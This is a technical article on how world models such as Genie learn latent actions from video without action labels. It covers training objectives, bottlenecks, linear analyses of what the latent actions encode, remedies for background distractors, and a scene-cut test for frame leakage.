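# Interpreting the latent actions that world models learn from unlabelled video

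## How a model infers actions from video that has no action labels

Genie (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) is a video model from Google DeepMind that turns one picture into a small world a person can play in. The user supplies a photograph, a sketch or a generated image and picks a whole number from 0 to 7, and the model produces the next frame. The user then picks another number, and so on. The eight numbers work as buttons, but nobody at DeepMind assigned them meanings such as "jump" or "left". The model learned them from recordings of platform games (side-on games of running and jumping) that contained only pictures, with no record of the keys the players had pressed. A new user has to try each button to find out what it does, though Bruce and colleagues report that each one keeps its effect from picture to picture.

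Each of the eight buttons stands for a latent action, a small hidden variable that a model infers from video to explain how one frame became the next. Some models, such as Genie, choose it from a fixed list, and others compute it as a short string of numbers. Researchers want these variables because video is plentiful but almost none of it records the controls. Robot recordings that include the controls usually require a person to operate the robot by hand, which is slow. If a model can infer a substitute for the missing controls, researchers can use ordinary video to build a simulated world or train a robot. The inferred actions have no labels, so someone must then work out what each one means.

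### Two networks and one error

A game character standing on a ledge in one frame may be slightly to the left, slightly to the right, or in the air in the next. The past frames don't show which of these will happen. A network that predicts the next frame from them alone, and is trained to minimize squared error, therefore does best by predicting the average of the possible frames, which is a blur.

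A latent action model supplies that information with a pair of networks. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, give the plainest version, under the name LAPO. The inverse model, I, takes some past frames, the present frame and the frame that came next, and outputs the latent action z. The forward model, F, takes the same past and present frames together with z, but never the next frame itself, and outputs a prediction of it. Writing oₜ for the frame at time t, and k for the number of earlier frames that both networks receive:

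zₜ = I(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

ôₜ₊₁ = F(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, zₜ)

loss = ‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖²

Training adjusts both networks together to reduce this loss. F receives information about the next frame only through z, so the inverse model learns to encode in z, the latent action, whatever most improves the prediction. No term in the loss refers to an agent, a key press or an intention, so z need not represent any of these.

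Without a further constraint, the inverse model could copy the whole next frame into z and the forward model could output that copy. This would give perfect predictions without either model learning anything about actions. Schmidt and Jiang expected this, so they added a bottleneck, a limit on how much information z can hold. Designers create a bottleneck by using few codes or few dimensions, adding noise, or enforcing sparsity. Because the forward model already has the earlier frames, a tight bottleneck leaves room for little more than the difference between the present frame and the next. In a deterministic environment, the agent's action is one very short description of that difference. For example, given the ledge and the rules of the game, "right" is enough to reconstruct the next frame.

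Schmidt and Jiang present that last step as a hypothesis about what the model will learn in training. Their tests on the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark support it, since the latent actions often formed clusters that matched the true controls. The hypothesis is less reliable for other footage, such as a street scene, where the image also changes because a passer-by walks through or the camera shakes. The loss includes those pixels like any others.

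Because the inverse model needs the next frame, it can label a recording but cannot choose what to do, since the next frame does not exist yet when the choice is made. Anything that acts through latent actions therefore needs a person or a policy (a model that chooses actions from what it observes) to supply them. Giving past frames to both networks can also lead them to learn a z whose meaning depends on those frames, so that the same value stands for different actions in different situations. Schmidt and Jiang accept that this may happen, and it is one of their reasons for the bottleneck they chose.

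### Vector quantisation

The bottleneck in LAPO, and later in Genie, is vector quantisation, which amounts to rounding. The model keeps a codebook, a list of vectors whose length the designer fixes in advance. The inverse model computes a vector, and the system replaces it with the nearest entry in the codebook. Only that entry, called a code, reaches the forward model. In Genie, the codes are the eight buttons.

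Rounding makes training harder because a small change in the inverse model's output usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the gradient of the loss doesn't show which way to adjust the output. The common remedy, the straight-through estimator, passes the gradient back as though the rounding had not happened. Training also moves the codebook entries to positions that improve prediction.

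A choice among eight codes carries at most three bits per step. A colour frame at Genie's training resolution of 160 by 90 pixels takes about 346,000 bits uncompressed, so a single code cannot carry a copy of it. Quantisation also forces the inverse model to reuse the same few codes in every situation, which Schmidt and Jiang hoped would discourage codes whose meaning changes with the scene.

The number assigned to each latent action is arbitrary. Swapping entries 2 and 5 in the codebook doesn't change the vectors that reach the forward model, so its predictions and loss stay the same. Training may well produce a code for jumping, but nothing in training could determine which number that code gets.

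### Genie, from training to play

Genie has three components and about 11 billion parameters. The video tokenizer, with 200 million, compresses frames into discrete tokens drawn from a list of 1,024. This is also vector quantisation, but the entries describe pieces of the picture rather than actions. The latent action model, with 300 million, is the pair of networks described above, and its codebook holds eight vectors of 32 numbers each. It works on raw pixels because a version that worked on the tokens gave users less control. The dynamics model, with 10.1 billion, is Genie's world model. It is a forward model that predicts the tokens of the next frame from the tokens of past frames and the latent actions, so it can generate what happens next under chosen actions.

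Bruce and colleagues trained the tokenizer first, then the latent action model and the dynamics model at the same time. They blocked the dynamics model's errors from flowing back into the latent actions. The codes were therefore shaped by the latent action model's own decoder, a forward model that is not part of the finished product, while the dynamics model only learned to respond to them. As a result, a code's effect in play depends on a different network from the one that shaped what it recorded in training. The two should match, since both networks learned from the same video, but the design does not guarantee it.

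The team searched public internet video for platform games and cut the results into 55 million clips of 16 seconds, about 244,000 hours. Much of this footage was poor because menu screens and streamers' faces blocked the game. Team members rated 10,000 videos by hand, trained a small classifier on the best and worst, and used it to select 6.8 million clips, or roughly 30,000 hours. These clips run at ten frames per second, so each code covers a tenth of a second of play. The team also trained a smaller model, with 2.5 billion parameters, on robot recordings without using the recorded actions that came with them.

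At play time, Bruce and colleagues discard the latent action model except for its codebook. The tokenizer converts the starting picture into tokens, and the user enters a number that selects one of the codebook's eight vectors. The dynamics model uses the tokens and the vector to predict the next frame's tokens, which the tokenizer's decoder turns back into pixels. The loop repeats at about one frame per second, with a memory of 16 frames. Someone who has only the playable system can choose actions but cannot recover the codes for a recorded video, because that requires the discarded model. Outsiders do not have even the playable system, since DeepMind released neither the trained model nor its data, though Bruce and colleagues describe a small version that runs on a single mid-range processor.

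### Where the method came from

The idea of inferring unnamed actions first and naming them later is older than Genie. Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2018), in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, compared it to watching a friend play a video game and then taking over the joystick: the watcher already knows what moves there are, and needs a little practice to learn which control produces which. Their method, ILPO, had no inverse model. A forward model G made one prediction for every latent action on a short list, and training corrected only the prediction closest to the truth:

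loss = min over z of ‖Δₜ − G(sₜ, z)‖²

Here sₜ is the current state and Δₜ the change that followed. Correcting every prediction would have pulled them all back to the same average. Correcting only the winner has a cost of its own, because a latent action that never wins never learns, and a few can end up taking everything. Schmidt and Jiang found that ILPO broke down when they trained it on more than one Procgen level at a time. The survey *From Video to Control* (2026) treats such collapse as a recurring failure of short lists learned from observation alone, and as a reason not to assume that every code is a separate control. (Ashley Edwards, the first author of ILPO, later worked on Genie.)

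*Learning what you can do before doing anything* (Rybkin, Pertsch and colleagues, 2018) used a continuous latent action, z. Its system, CLASP, penalised the amount of information in z and also trained a network to combine several successive latent actions into one that could be used to predict the frame at the end of the sequence. The paper also illustrates why a latent action should be more than a map of moving pixels. A robot arm swinging from twelve o'clock to nine and one swinging from three to twelve produce quite different patterns of motion on screen, even though both make the same quarter turn anticlockwise.

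*Playable Video Generation* (Menapace, Lathuilière and colleagues, 2021) introduced CADDY, a system that lets a person control generated video. CADDY was trained on tennis footage, robot footage and a video game. It split each change between frames into a discrete label for what the agent did and a continuous remainder for how the agent did it, and the player chose only the label. To guard against collapse, one term in the loss rewarded the model for using all of its labels. CADDY assumed a single agent in view and could only continue scenes of the kind it had trained on. Genie dropped several of these assumptions, trained at a larger scale, and could start from pictures unlike anything in its training set.

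### Steering a world, or training a policy

A latent action can serve as the control input to a world model. In Genie and CADDY, a person chooses an action code and the model generates the resulting frames. To learn what a code means, a person can start twice from the same frame, choose a different code each time, and compare the results.

A latent action can also serve as a training target for a policy. In *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024) adapted Genie's latent action model to robotics to create LAPA. They first train the model's two networks on unlabelled video. The inverse model then labels every frame with codes, and a large vision-language model learns to predict those codes from the current image and a written instruction. Finally, they fine-tune this policy on a small set of robot recordings that include real actions. In a simulated block-pushing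 task, a policy pretrained on 181,000 unlabelled recordings and fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled ones succeeded in 62 per cent of familiar cases. The success rate was 15.6 per cent without pretraining and 77 per cent with real action labels throughout. The codes therefore contained information that was useful to the robot, but the success rates don't show what that information was.

In the last stage of training LAPA, Ye and colleagues replaced the part of the network that outputs latent action codes with a new part that outputs robot movements. The latent actions shaped the policy, but the finished robot never produces one. Researchers can therefore study Genie's latent actions by feeding them in and watching the results, but for a LAPA robot they have to look at how latent actions were used in training. The same model can still serve both purposes, controlling a world model and training a policy.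 Ye and colleagues also ran their forward model as a small world model, with the policy choosing the codes, and Bruce and colleagues used Genie's inverse model to label game footage for a policy.

### Systems of 2026 and the later Genies

Recent robotics systems keep the two networks, but many no longer predict pixels. *ReLAP* (Praveen, Rouzbayani and colleagues, 2026) predicts the internal features of a frozen, pretrained vision network, and its latent action is a vector of 16 numbers that covers 0.4 seconds. It also chains four predictions, feeding each into the next, so that an error at the end of the chain corrects the latent actions at the beginning. Like Ye and colleagues, the team removes the latent-action parts before deploying the robot. *RepWAM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only four numbers. Its forward model uses them to shift the existing visual features around the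 scene, then adds a correction for changes that shifting cannot explain. A single model then learns to predict both future scenes and the latent actions between them, which combines the two uses in one network.

In *DreamX*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) extract latent actions from a large pretrained video generator, with four tokens for each compressed frame. They can apply latent actions from a video of a human hand to a picture of a robot, and they also train a policy to predict a compressed form of the latent actions. Their training includes real robot actions wherever the recordings have them, so it is not wholly label-free. Training data have also become more varied. The latent action model in *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) trained on over 12,000 hours of mostly first-person video of people handling objects,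 along with robot video.

These changes make the latent actions harder to interpret. A researcher can test each of eight discrete actions in a scene, but can't test every possible setting of 16 unlabelled continuous numbers, any of which may matter only in combination with others.

The later Genie models have named controls. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, describe a model that takes a keyboard and mouse action at every step, with W for forward and the space bar for jump. They mention training on "a large-scale video dataset" but do not explain where the accompanying actions came from. The announcement is consistent with DeepMind recording keys during play, using an inverse model trained on labelled footage, or tying keys to latent actions afterwards. For Genie 3, Google DeepMind (2025) listed a limited action space among the model's weaknesses, and noted that typed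 "world events" could change much more, though the agent itself would not necessarily cause those changes. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced steering with Google's Gemini models. Users move with the keyboard and type instructions as they go, and Gemini also steers the scene between inputs, as NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) reported. A change on screen in Genie 4 may therefore come from neither the key nor the typed text. Findings about the original Genie's eight codes should not count as findings about these later models without separate evidence that they work in the same way.

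### What an interpreter has to find out

The training loss guarantees only that a model's latent actions helped to predict video. Someone interpreting a trained model without notes might start with the video itself, looking for changes that were frequent enough, and covered enough pixels, for the model to encode them with its limited capacity. They could then check whether the latent actions also carry some of the next frame's content, which the bottleneck is meant to keep out. Replacing one latent action with another, with everything else fixed, would show how the generated world changes. If real controls exist for part of the footage, they could also test how much of them a simple predictor can recover from the latent actions.

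A latent action code that makes a character jump in one game might do something else, or nothing, in another. A second training run on the same video might divide the same movements into different codes, so a list of what each code means in the first model would be wrong for the second. How many labelled examples are needed to map the latent actions to a real joystick or robot arm, and how much of their meaning comes from that mapping? If a robot learned from latent actions but no longer produces them, what can an auditor inspect?

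## Predicting from the training video what the latent actions will contain

Someone who has only a model's training video can predict a good deal about its latent actions. Training favours whatever information most reduces the error in the predicted frame, and the video shows where that error will come from. When a fixed camera films a robot arm over an empty table, nearly all the change between frames comes from the arm. A camera on a person's head may record more change when the wearer looks round than when they pick up a cup, so the latent actions of a model trained on that video may mostly encode head turns.

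*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) expresses this intuition mathematically, replacing the two deep networks with matrices to make a latent action model simple enough to solve exactly.

### The linear model

Treat a frame as a list of numbers, o, and suppose that the next frame, o′, adds two changes to it:

o′ = o + q + e

Here q is the controllable change, which the agent's action a causes. A fixed matrix X turns the action into its effect on the picture, so q = Xa. The other term, e, is the exogenous change, which the agent did not cause. The inverse model and the forward model become

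z = Co + Do′

ô′ = Ao + Bz

Training adjusts the matrices A, B, C and D to minimise the average squared error between ô′ and o′. The latent action z has far fewer dimensions than a frame, and this is the bottleneck. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

ô′ = (A + BC + BD)o + BD(q + e)

The prediction error therefore has one part that depends on the present frame, o − (A + BC + BD)o, and another that depends on the changes, (q + e) − BD(q + e). Zhang and colleagues assume that the changes are uncorrelated with the present frame, so the two parts contribute separately to the loss. Since A appears only in the part that depends on the frame, training can choose A to make that part zero, whatever the other matrices are. This leaves

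loss = average of ‖(q + e) − BD(q + e)‖²

D compresses the total change into the few numbers of z, and B reconstructs the change from them. Principal component analysis gives the compression with the least squared error. It keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and the error that remains is the variance in the directions it drops. Only the sum q + e enters the calculation, so variance from a waving curtain counts as much as variance from the agent's arm.

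As a toy example, suppose the agent moves along one direction with a variance of 1, the background moves independently along a perpendicular direction with a variance of 4, and the latent action z is a single number. If z encodes the background, the forward model fails to predict only the agent's motion, and the loss is 1. If z encodes the agent, the loss is 4, and mixtures of the two fall in between. Training therefore produces a latent action that describes only the background, and a probe (a small predictor trained on frozen latent actions) would recover nothing about the agent from it. If the background's variance were 0.25 instead, the same model would encode the agent, with a loss of 0.25.

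In real video, the background often moves with the agent, as when a camera follows a runner. If the two motions in the noisy version of the example have a correlation of 0.5, the direction of greatest variance is mostly background motion with a little agent motion. A linear probe on z would then recover about 36 per cent of the variance in the agent's motion, even though z mainly encodes the background.

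The same ranking applies among the agent's own actions. If z has fewer dimensions than the real action, it keeps the actions with the largest visible effect. Swinging a robot arm changes far more pixels than closing its gripper, so z is more likely to leave out the gripper, even when the gripper matters to the task.

Zhang and colleagues checked the algebra on synthetic data, with frames of 128 numbers and actions of 8. The exogenous change came from a simulated second agent, also with 8 action dimensions. Its standard deviation was either 0.5 or 2.0, compared with 1 for the controllable change, which gives the same variances as the toy example. At 0.5, as the latent action grew, it captured the controllable change first, and eight dimensions was the best size. At 2.0, it captured the second agent's movements first, and latent actions of every size included them. Unstructured noise, such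 as the grain of a camera sensor, did much less harm because it adds the same variance in every direction and so leaves the directions' ranking by variance unchanged.

A researcher can run this analysis on real footage without the model. Subtracting each frame from the next, at the resolution and frame interval used in training, gives samples of q + e. Their leading principal components, displayed as images, show where most of the change occurs. A moving object changes different pixels at each position, which spreads its motion over many components, so it also helps to compare the total squared change inside the agent's outline with the total outside it.

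Real models differ from the linear one in several ways. Pixels don't add up as the equation requires, since a passer-by who walks in front of the agent replaces the agent's pixels. Deep networks can also represent movements that matrices cannot. Many models choose latent actions from a codebook, whereas Zhang and colleagues analysed only continuous ones. At least in the toy example, a codebook would not change the outcome. With two codes and normally distributed motions, dividing the data by background motion leaves a loss of about 2.45, compared with about 4.36 for agent motion. For deep models, the linear result is only a prediction that experiments have to confirm.

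### Footage of experts

The derivation assumed that the present frame doesn't help predict the change that follows. This assumption fails for recordings of skilled people. An expert player at the edge of a pit nearly always jumps, and the forward model's input frame shows the pit, so the model can learn to predict the jump without the latent action.

To study this, Zhang and colleagues split the action into a part that the present frame determines and a random part. When they solve for A again, they get an extra term that lets the forward model account for the effects of the predictable part whenever the latent action does not. The latent action then needs to encode only the random part. In their simulations, the more predictable the actions were, the less information z contained about them.

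In the toy example with the calm background, the latent action encoded the agent because the agent's motion had a variance of 1 and the background's had 0.25. Suppose the present frame now predicts 90 per cent of the variance in the agent's motion. That leaves 0.1 for the latent action to explain, which is less than the background's 0.25, so training makes the latent action encode the background instead. The agent still accounts for most of the movement on screen, so anyone forecasting from the amount of movement alone would wrongly expect the latent action to encode the agent.

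This also affects what a person sees when trying out latent actions. In platform games, players run to the right most of the time, so a world model trained on such footage might move the character to the right under every code, with the codes controlling only departures from this habit. Zhang and colleagues recommend collecting more random or exploratory behaviour. In most robot recordings, by contrast, a person steers the arm towards a goal.

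### Scene content in the latent action

A latent action can also contain part of the present frame, because the forward model has its own copy of that frame and can subtract any duplication. If z contributes (q + e) + αo, the forward model can add (1 − α)o, and the total is o′ for every value of α. The loss is therefore the same for every α, and training does not favour α = 0. If α is not 0, the same movement produces different latent actions in two different rooms, as does no movement at all.

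Zhang and colleagues show why a cropping scheme from IGOR, an earlier robotics model, helps. The inverse model receives both frames under one random crop. The forward model receives the present frame under a different random crop and predicts the next frame under that second crop. A copy of the scene passed through z adds error because it no longer lines up with the frame the forward model must predict, while a description of the movement remains useful.

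In the linear model, a random vector κ₁ added to both of the inverse model's frames, and another, κ₂, added to the forward model's input and target, stand in for the two crops. The loss gains two terms, ‖B(C + D)κ₁‖² and ‖κ₂ − Aκ₂‖². Both are zero when C = −D and A passes the frame through unchanged. The latent action is then

z = D(o′ − o) = D(q + e)

The formula no longer contains the present frame, so two identical frames give z = 0 in every scene. In the simulations, random vectors with a tenth of the variance of the frames produced a large improvement. But the formula still contains the exogenous change e, so shared cropping removes the scenery from the latent action but not the movement of the background.

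### Deep models trained on moving backgrounds

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues tested deep networks on four simulated bodies that run, hop or walk in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025). Their videos came from the Distracting Control Suite, which plays real footage behind the body, shakes the camera and changes the body's colour. They recorded 5,000 runs for each body, with 60 background videos. They chose the hardest setting in which a policy trained on all the true actions could still match the expert, so they could attribute any shortfall to the latent actions.

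LAPO, the basic latent action model, did poorly. Removing its codebook greatly improved the latent actions learned from clean video but made almost no difference on video with distractors. Nikulin and colleagues then modified LAPO to make LAOM, which compares frames up to ten steps apart in its inverse model, uses latent actions of 8,192 numbers instead of 128, and predicts learned features rather than pixels. The researchers also applied random shifts, rotations and perspective changes to the frames.

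Together these changes improved the latent actions eightfold, as measured by a linear probe for the true action. But policies trained on them improved at most twofold, and did only slightly better than policies trained directly on the few labelled runs. Nikulin and colleagues think the main reason is the size of the latent action. It contained a lot of background as well as the true action, and the policy had to learn to predict all of it.

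The largest gain came from using labels earlier. Labelled recordings usually link latent actions to real controls at the end. Nikulin and colleagues also used them while training the latent action model, adding a loss term for predicting the true action from z by a linear map. Labels on about 2.5 per cent of the data multiplied downstream performance by 4.2 on average, to 0.44, where a policy trained on every true action scores 1. The labels also made compact latent actions workable. Reducing them from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered performance by 16 per cent with labels and 63 per cent without.

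Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in the linear model. In the simulation where the second agent's movements had dominated the latent action, labels on 1 per cent of the data were enough to recover the real action. Their proof assumes that the controllable and exogenous changes lie in perpendicular directions and that z has at least as many dimensions as the action. It guarantees complete removal of the exogenous change only in the artificial limit where the label term outweighs everything else.

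Labels had limits for Nikulin and colleagues too. When they trained on three of the bodies and took labels only from the fourth, the policy did no better than one that only imitated the labelled runs. Even with label supervision, they could reconstruct the background videos from the model's internal representation of the frames. If a model had action labels in training, its latent actions will probably contain more of the real action, but they may still contain other parts of the scene.

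### Why the background gets in

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend the linear model by giving the background its own state, which changes independently of the agent. The forward model then has to predict the background's next state too, and it can get information about that state only through the latent action. They prove that every latent action that minimises the loss depends on the background's next state, provided that the exogenous change varies in every direction a frame can.

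That condition explains why the toy example could produce a latent action free of background. The background in that example moved only in a direction of its own, but in real video, camera shake and changing light also alter the agent's pixels. The theorem doesn't determine how much the background contaminates the latent action, and the amount could be slight.

Lee and colleagues calculate the average strength of the exogenous change by multiplying the probability that the background changes between frames by the average squared size of the resulting change in whatever the model predicts. A few scene cuts or flashes can therefore raise the average a lot, even in otherwise calm footage. For example, a hard cut with a squared size of 400 that occurs once in 100 frames contributes as much as a flicker with a squared size of 4 that occurs in every frame.

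The probability depends on the footage, but the size also depends on how the model represents a frame. In robot video, a model that received features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, often attended to the regions involved in handling objects, while a model trained on raw pixels often attended to the background. So the same video can lead to different forecasts for different models. If a model predicts features, the analysis of frame differences should use those features.

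The theory also explains several remedies. An action label stays the same when only the background differs, so training the latent action to predict the label makes it more consistent across backgrounds. Optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved, works similarly where the background has little effect on it. Another remedy uses paired recordings of the same movement against two backgrounds or from two viewpoints. The model infers the latent action from one recording and uses it to predict the other, so the latent action keeps the changes common to both.

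To go beyond linear models, Lee and colleagues trained a deep model with a codebook on a grid of 16 pixels. A square followed a fixed path through the top three rows while the bottom row flickered at random. The present frame determined every action, as in the extreme case of expert data. As the flicker grew stronger, the ordinary model encoded more of it, while models trained with labels or paired backgrounds still left it out. The problem therefore also occurs with quantisation and non-linear networks, and the remedies still work, though this test world was far simpler than any real video.

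### Masks, flow and geometry in place of labels

Several teams have tried to identify the agent's movement without action labels. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM 2.1, a segmentation model that traces an object's outline through a video once someone has drawn a box around it. The paper's method, MaskLAM, counts prediction errors only inside the agent's outline. The networks still receive the whole frame, but encoding the background no longer reduces the loss.

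They compared masks with label supervision on the Distracting Control Suite and on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World with moving backgrounds. In the probe columns, 0 means a linear probe recovers the true action perfectly, and in the performance columns, 1 means performance equal to that of the expert that collected the data.

| Training method | Control Suite, probe error | Control Suite, return | Meta-World, probe error | Meta-World, success |
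|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Label supervision | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Masks from SAM 2.1 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

Fechner and colleagues conclude that masks work as well as label supervision. The Meta-World results support this, but on the Control Suite, labels still produced much better policies, even though the probe errors were almost equal. They suggest that latent actions trained with labels hold up better when a policy drifts into situations unlike its training data.

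Masks work best when the agent and the exogenous change occupy different pixels. The Control Suite doesn't meet this condition, because camera shake and changes in the agent's colour alter the agent's own pixels. Rough outlines did little harm on Meta-World. The method still had lower probe error than the other label-free methods when the overlap with the true outline fell to about 40 per cent. The choice of outline also affects what the latent action is likely to contain. If the mask covers only a robot arm, errors in predicting a cup that the arm pushes don't count, so the latent action may describe the arm's movement and omit the cup's.

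In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) divided each frame into separate objects before inferring latent actions, and recovered about half of the performance lost to distractors. They chose the relevant objects with a probe trained on labelled actions, so the method still needs labels. When Fechner and colleagues tested a version of the method, it did well on Meta-World but worse than LAPO on the Control Suite.

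*LAOF* (Bu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses optical flow in place of action labels, training latent actions to predict the flow as well as the next frame. On four Procgen games, this raised the accuracy of recovering the true action by 16 percentage points over LAPO, compared with 13 points for label supervision on 1 per cent of the data. On LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks, labels helped more than flow, raising the success rate by 9 points compared with 4. Using both raised it by more than 11. Flow continued to help until about 10 per cent of the data had labels.

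Flow excludes a still background but does not distinguish the agent from a passer-by. Where other things moved, Bu and colleagues had to mask the agent using text prompts, and they report that such masks often miss it. Their method also assumes a fixed camera. A theorem in *OrthoMotion* (2026) shows that for any assumed sideways or forward movement of the camera, and any assumed distances to the objects, some movement of the objects would produce exactly the same motion in the image. Flow alone therefore cannot separate the camera's movement from the objects' movement.

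Extra information about the scene's geometry can narrow this down. In *GeoLAM*, Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 19,860 hours of human video without action labels. During training, a second network estimated how points in the scene moved in three dimensions and how surfaces turned, and the model had to predict those estimates from the latent actions. The method also subtracts the median motion across the image, which removes much of the movement shared by the whole picture. This supervision cut the average error of probes for robot commands from 0.46 to 0.29. Xie and colleagues leave severe occlusion and complex camera motion to future work. The training target gives more weight to regions that move more, so another person moving in view would presumably influence the latent actions too.

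With a head-mounted camera, singling out the right object is not enough, because a cup at rest shifts right in the image when the wearer turns left. *EgoLAM* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the measured camera motion directly to the forward model, so the latent action no longer has to supply it. An expert's predictable actions are likewise left out of a latent action because the forward model already has the information. *EgoLAM* also trains the latent actions to predict the measured motion of both wrists, which raised the share of wrist motion that a probe could recover from 0.35 to 0.56.

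The team then trained eight models on the same video, about 1,057 hours. EgoLAM scored 0.53 on this measure, GeoLAM 0.43 and LAPA, the robotics model based on Genie's method, 0.11. The test favours EgoLAM because it learned to predict wrist motion, but EgoLAM also did better than LAPA in a comparison on real head turns. For small turns, their errors in wrist position were similar, at 2.7 centimetres for EgoLAM and 2.8 for LAPA. For large turns, EgoLAM's error was 5.5 centimetres and LAPA's was 9.6.

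These methods reduce but don't eliminate the need for action labels. During latent action training, masks and flow can match or beat a small number of labels on some benchmarks but do worse on others. EgoLAM's wrist measurements are a kind of action label, taken from people instead of robots. The robot policies in these studies still needed labelled recordings to turn latent actions into commands. Most of the substitutes also depend on someone deciding what counts as the agent, whether through a box, a text prompt or a wrist sensor. Knowing that decision gives an interpreter a strong clue to what the latent actions describe.

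### A checklist for the training video

- What changes most between frames, at the resolution and interval used in training and in the pixels or features that the model predicts?
- Does the camera move, and is it attached to the agent?
- Which background movements accompany the agent's actions, such as a camera that follows or an opponent that reacts?
- How often do cuts, flashes or menu screens interrupt the footage?
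- How well could a viewer guess the agent's next action from the present frame alone?
- Which important actions change only a few pixels?
- Did training use shared crops, action labels, masks, flow or measured poses, and whose movement did they single out?

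## Choosing how much a latent action may carry, and checking for leaked frames

The training video largely determines which changes a latent action encodes first, and the bottleneck determines how many more it can encode. Suppose the footage shows someone playing the guitar. With only a few codes, a model might distinguish a hand moving up the neck from one moving down. A person could quickly name both codes, but neither would show which strings the fingers press. A looser bottleneck lets the latent action encode the position of each finger as well. A very loose one lets it encode a picture of the hand in its next position, which the forward model could simply display. This is called leakage, because the latent action carries the content of the next frame instead of a description of the change.

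Designers have to find a suitable limit by experiment. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) tried three kinds of bottleneck at a range of strengths, keeping the rest of the model the same, and tested the results for leakage.

### Three ways to limit the information

In each case, training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty that depends on the latent action:

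loss = ‖sₜ₊₁ − F(s₀, …, sₜ, zₜ)‖₁ + penalty(zₜ)

Here s stands for the features of a frame, F is the forward model, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences.

Quantisation, the method in LAPO and Genie, rounds the inverse model's output u to the nearest codebook entry, eₖ:

z = eₖ, where k is the entry that minimises ‖u − eₖ‖

penalty = ‖sg(u) − eₖ‖² + 0.25 ‖u − sg(eₖ)‖²

The symbol sg marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. The first term moves the codebook entry towards the output, and the second keeps the output close to the entry. These terms make the rounding work, but the length of the list limits the information, because one code from a list of K carries at most log₂K bits. Garrido and colleagues tried lists of 16 to 32,768 codes, which raises the limit only from 4 to 15 bits per code.

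The second method adds noise, as in a variational autoencoder (VAE). For each number in the latent action, the inverse model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the system draws the number at random from that range:

zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is standard normal noise

penalty = β · ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, whatever the frames show. The latent action is then pure noise. To carry information, the model has to move the means apart or narrow the spreads, and both raise the penalty. Without the μᵢ² term, it could make the means so large that the noise no longer mattered. The sum without β, averaged over the data, is an upper limit on the information in z. For example, a number with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 adds about 3.3 bits to that limit, slightly more than one of Genie's eight codes can carry. A larger β makes each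 bit more expensive. (The paper prints this penalty with a minus sign, which would reward information instead of limiting it.)

Sparsity, the third method, pushes most of the numbers in z towards zero:

penalty = λ Σ |zᵢ| + max(√D − ‖z‖², 0) + spreading terms

D is the number of dimensions. With the first term alone, the model could reduce the penalty without removing information by shrinking all the numbers and letting the forward model scale them up again. The second term therefore penalises latent action vectors that are too short. The spreading terms are meant to make each number vary across examples, keep the numbers uncorrelated and centre them on zero. A larger λ gives sparser latent actions.

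### Results on web video

Garrido and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained on YoutubeTemporal-1B, a large collection of YouTube videos. Many earlier studies used games or tabletop robots, where one agent causes most of the change. Web video also contains people dancing, cars driving into view and leaves moving in the wind, and no single body appears in all the videos.

The clips have 16 frames at four frames per second. A frozen, pretrained video network, V-JEPA 2, converts them into features. The inverse and forward models train together on those features, and each latent action has 128 numbers by default. Unlike in Genie, the same forward model helps shape the latent actions and generates the world. A separate decoder turns predicted features back into pictures for people to inspect.

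The team judged how much a latent action carried by the model's prediction error on web video. Everything else in training was the same, so they took a lower error to mean that the latent action carried more. They compared the results with two reference models, one with no latent action and one with an unconstrained latent action. By changing β or λ, they could place noisy and sparse models almost anywhere between the two. Quantised models stayed close to the model with no latent action, even with the longest codebooks. A longer codebook adds few bits, which may be part of the reason. The team also stopped lengthening the codebook once some codes went unused.

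In one test clip, a man enters a room and walks across it. The model's prediction showed him entering and moving when the latent actions were noisy or sparse, but something closer to a blob when they were quantised. On clips of people handling objects, quantised models reproduced the rough motion but had trouble with details such as an object's rotation.

The strength of the bottleneck also mattered within a single method. Under the strongest noise penalty, no person appeared in the room. As the team weakened the penalty, a figure appeared, then gained a clearer outline and more accurate leg movements. Beyond that point, weakening the penalty further made little difference.

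These predictions use latent actions inferred from the real next frame, so a model could have produced the man by copying him. Two details suggest that it did not copy him exactly. The predicted figure's shirt was the wrong colour, and when the team gave a clip of a person entering to a sparse model trained only on robot recordings, the model predicted a robot arm instead. The latent action seems to have encoded that something entered and where, while the forward model supplied an appearance it had learned in training.

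### The scene-cut test

To look for copying more systematically, Garrido and colleagues joined unrelated videos:

1. Measure the prediction error on an ordinary video, A, using latent actions inferred from its own frames.
2. Replace the end of A with the end of another video, B.
3. At the join, give the inverse model the last frame from A and the first from B, and record the latent action.
4. Give the forward model that latent action and the frames from A, and have it predict the first frame from B.
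5. Compare the error at the join with the error on the original video.

The error hardly changes if the latent action contains a full copy of the next frame, because the forward model can then display B's frame as easily as A's. It rises sharply if the latent action contains only a description of movement, since that can't supply an unrelated scene.

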